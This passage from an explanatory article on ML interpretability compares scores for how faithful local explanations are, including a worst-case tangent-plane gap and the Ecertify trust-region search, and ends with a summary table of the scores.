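These scores are of limited use for the patient's five-year question. Koriche and colleagues divide each numerical feature with more than four values into bins, so a rise in age from 50 to 60 either moves the patient to another bin or changes nothing, with no halfway point to examine. Changing each yes-or-no feature independently can also create records that belong to two age groups or none.

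### The largest gap

Averages can hide a narrow region where an explanation fails badly. A worst-case score uses the largest error instead. In 2019, Qin and colleagues used one in work on neural networks that resist small, deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. It is the largest gap between a function and its tangent plane within a ball around the case:

largest gap = max over δ of | f(x + δ) − f(x) − δ · ∇f(x) |

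where ∇f(x) is the list of slopes at x. On the saddle, the tangent plane at (0, 0) is x₁ + x₂, and the largest gap in the square is w². For w = 1, this is 1, compared with an RMSE of 0.42.

Like the largest gap from the secant, this score can reveal a narrow spike, but only if the search for the maximum finds it, so the largest gap found is a lower bound on the true maximum. In a tree model, the tangent plane is flat almost everywhere, so the score is the largest change in prediction within the ball.

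### Searching for a region where the explanation holds

An analyst can also fix the acceptable error and look for the largest region that satisfies it. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, do this with a method called Ecertify. It searches for the largest hypercube, centred on the case, in which the fidelity of an explanation never falls below a threshold θ. They define fidelity as

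1 − |model's prediction − explanation's prediction|

Their main experiments use θ = 0.75, which allows an error of 0.25, or 25 percentage points for a predicted risk. If a patient's risk rises by five points in ten years, an explanation in which age has no effect could easily pass. A doctor would need a threshold closer to 0.99. On the saddle, the tangent plane meets the 0.75 threshold up to a half-width of 0.5, but meets 0.99 only up to 0.1.

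Ecertify begins with a small cube and doubles its half-width until a cube fails. It then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest half-width that passed and the smallest that failed. On the saddle, a search starting at 0.2 with a perfect test would try 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and then approach 0.5 from above. The search does not retest the inside of a cube that has passed.

This kind of search is valid because a violation inside one cube is also inside every larger cube. The local linear trust region lacks this property because a long step can pass when a shorter one fails.

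To test a cube, Ecertify evaluates the model at up to Q points and rejects the cube if any of them has a fidelity below θ. Dhurandhar and colleagues propose three ways to choose the points:

- Uniform sampling spreads all Q points at random over the region.
- Incremental sampling works in rounds. Each round places random centres in the region and samples around them, with twice as many centres and half as many points per centre as the round before.
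- Adaptive sampling also starts from random centres, but repeatedly drops the half with the highest fidelity and samples more around the rest.

### What the guarantee covers

Suppose a fraction F of the region has a fidelity within a small margin ε of the lowest fidelity anywhere in the cube. A uniformly drawn point misses this part with probability 1 − F, and all Q points miss it with probability (1 − F)^Q, which is at most exp(−Q·F). The chance of finding a fidelity within ε of the minimum is therefore at least

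1 − exp(−Q·F)

If the cube violates the threshold by at least ε, this is also a lower bound on the chance of rejecting it. The bounds for the other two methods have the same form, but F is the fraction of points sampled around the best centre that come close to the minimum. This fraction can be much larger than under uniform sampling if a centre is near the violation.

If the patient's age ranges from 40 to 60 and the model's predictions violate the threshold during one month of that range, F is 1/240, and 1,000 uniform points have about a 98% chance of including a violation. If the violation also occurs only when the weight lies in an interval covering 1/240 of its range, F falls to 1/57,600 and the chance to less than 2%.

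F is unknown in practice, so Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from sampled fidelities, using either θ or the lowest sampled fidelity in place of the true minimum. They call the estimate based on θ conservative, but this assumes that the cube meets the threshold. If the sample misses a narrow region where fidelity falls below the threshold, the estimate won't reflect it, and the reported probability can be high for a cube that should have failed.

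Knowing a limit on the model's slope allows a firmer guarantee. Suppose the slope never exceeds l, the explanation is linear with a slope of length s, and the two agree at the case. The error is then at most (s + l) times the distance from the case. With s = 1, l = 1.5 and an allowed error of 0.25, the explanation is accurate enough everywhere within a distance of 0.1, and no sampling is needed. But the limit must be reliable, and querying the model isn't enough to establish one. A tree model has no such limit at its jumps.

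### What happens with more features

The volume of a violation can shrink very quickly as the number of features grows. Suppose a violation occupies a tenth of the range of every feature. With two features, F is 0.01, and at least one of 10,000 uniform points is practically certain to fall inside the violation. That probability drops to about 63% with four features, 1% with six, and about one in a million with ten.

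Dhurandhar and colleagues nevertheless report good results for a synthetic function with up to 10,000 features, constructed so that the correct half-width is 1/d for d features. With 1,000 features and 10,000 queries per region, all three methods returned about 0.001, which is correct. Uniform sampling took 0.6 seconds, adaptive sampling took 5.1, and a general-purpose optimisation method took 289.

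The synthetic function was probably an easy test. With 100 features and ten uniform points per region, the average half-width was 0.012, close to the correct 0.01. Ten points can reject oversized cubes this reliably only if violations fill much of each cube. Ecertify also certified some cubes that were too large. With ten features, where the correct half-width is 0.1, adaptive sampling returned an average of 0.142 with ten queries, and incremental sampling returned 0.117 even with 10,000.

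Dhurandhar and colleagues then applied Ecertify to two image data sets and two tabular ones, with explanations from LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. The correct half-widths are unknown for these data sets, so the main check was whether the search methods agreed, and they mostly did. They recommend uniform sampling for up to a few hundred features, incremental sampling for about 1,000, and adaptive sampling for tens of thousands.

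LIME's regions were typically much larger than SHAP's, but a larger region does not make LIME the better explanation for an individual case. SHAP usually matches the prediction for the case exactly, though it becomes inaccurate sooner as the feature values move away from that case. For one applicant in a data set on home equity loans, LIME had a fidelity of only 0.87 at the applicant's own feature values. For another applicant, LIME's fidelity was below 0.75 even at that point, so it had no valid region, while SHAP did.

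A large region could save work because one explanation can serve several similar cases. On the loan data, reusing LIME explanations this way cut model queries by about 80%. However, Dhurandhar and colleagues counted an applicant as covered even if only the most important 60% of the features were inside the cube. The guarantee does not apply to such applicants, although most of them met the threshold when checked.

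The half-width also depends on the units of the features. A cube with a half-width of 5 allows changes of up to 5 years and 5 kg, but converting the weights to pounds would reduce the 5 kg to about 2.3 kg. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest that the search could use boxes whose widths differ between features, which would let a doctor choose a sensible ratio of years to kilograms.

The table lists the question behind each score, along with the NLM for comparison.

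| Score | Question | Scale | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLM | Does the prediction change in proportion along this step? | Relative to variation along the step | Anything off the path |
| Surrogate R² | How well does a simple model reproduce the predictions around the case? | Relative to variation in the sample | Narrow failures, errors at the case itself |
| Surrogate RMSE | How large is the simple model's typical error around the case? | Units of the prediction | Whether the error is large relative to the variation |
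| Infidelity | Does the attribution predict the response to small random changes? | Squared units of the prediction | Rare large errors |
| DPC | Are the order and signs of the attributions right? | Changes in the prediction | The size of effects |
| Superposition, global | Does the prediction at the average point match the average prediction? | Units of the prediction, or log-probability | Bends that cancel |
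| Superposition, pairwise | Does the curve meet the secant at one point on the way to each neighbour? | Units of the prediction, or log-probability | Deviations elsewhere on those paths |
| Relevance error | Do cases with the same explanation get similar predictions? | Fixed scale | The effect of part of a change |
| Largest gap | How wrong can the tangent plane be within this region? | Units of the prediction | A maximum the search did not find |
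| Ecertify half-width | How far can all features move before the error exceeds a set limit? | Units of the features | Small violations, especially with many features |
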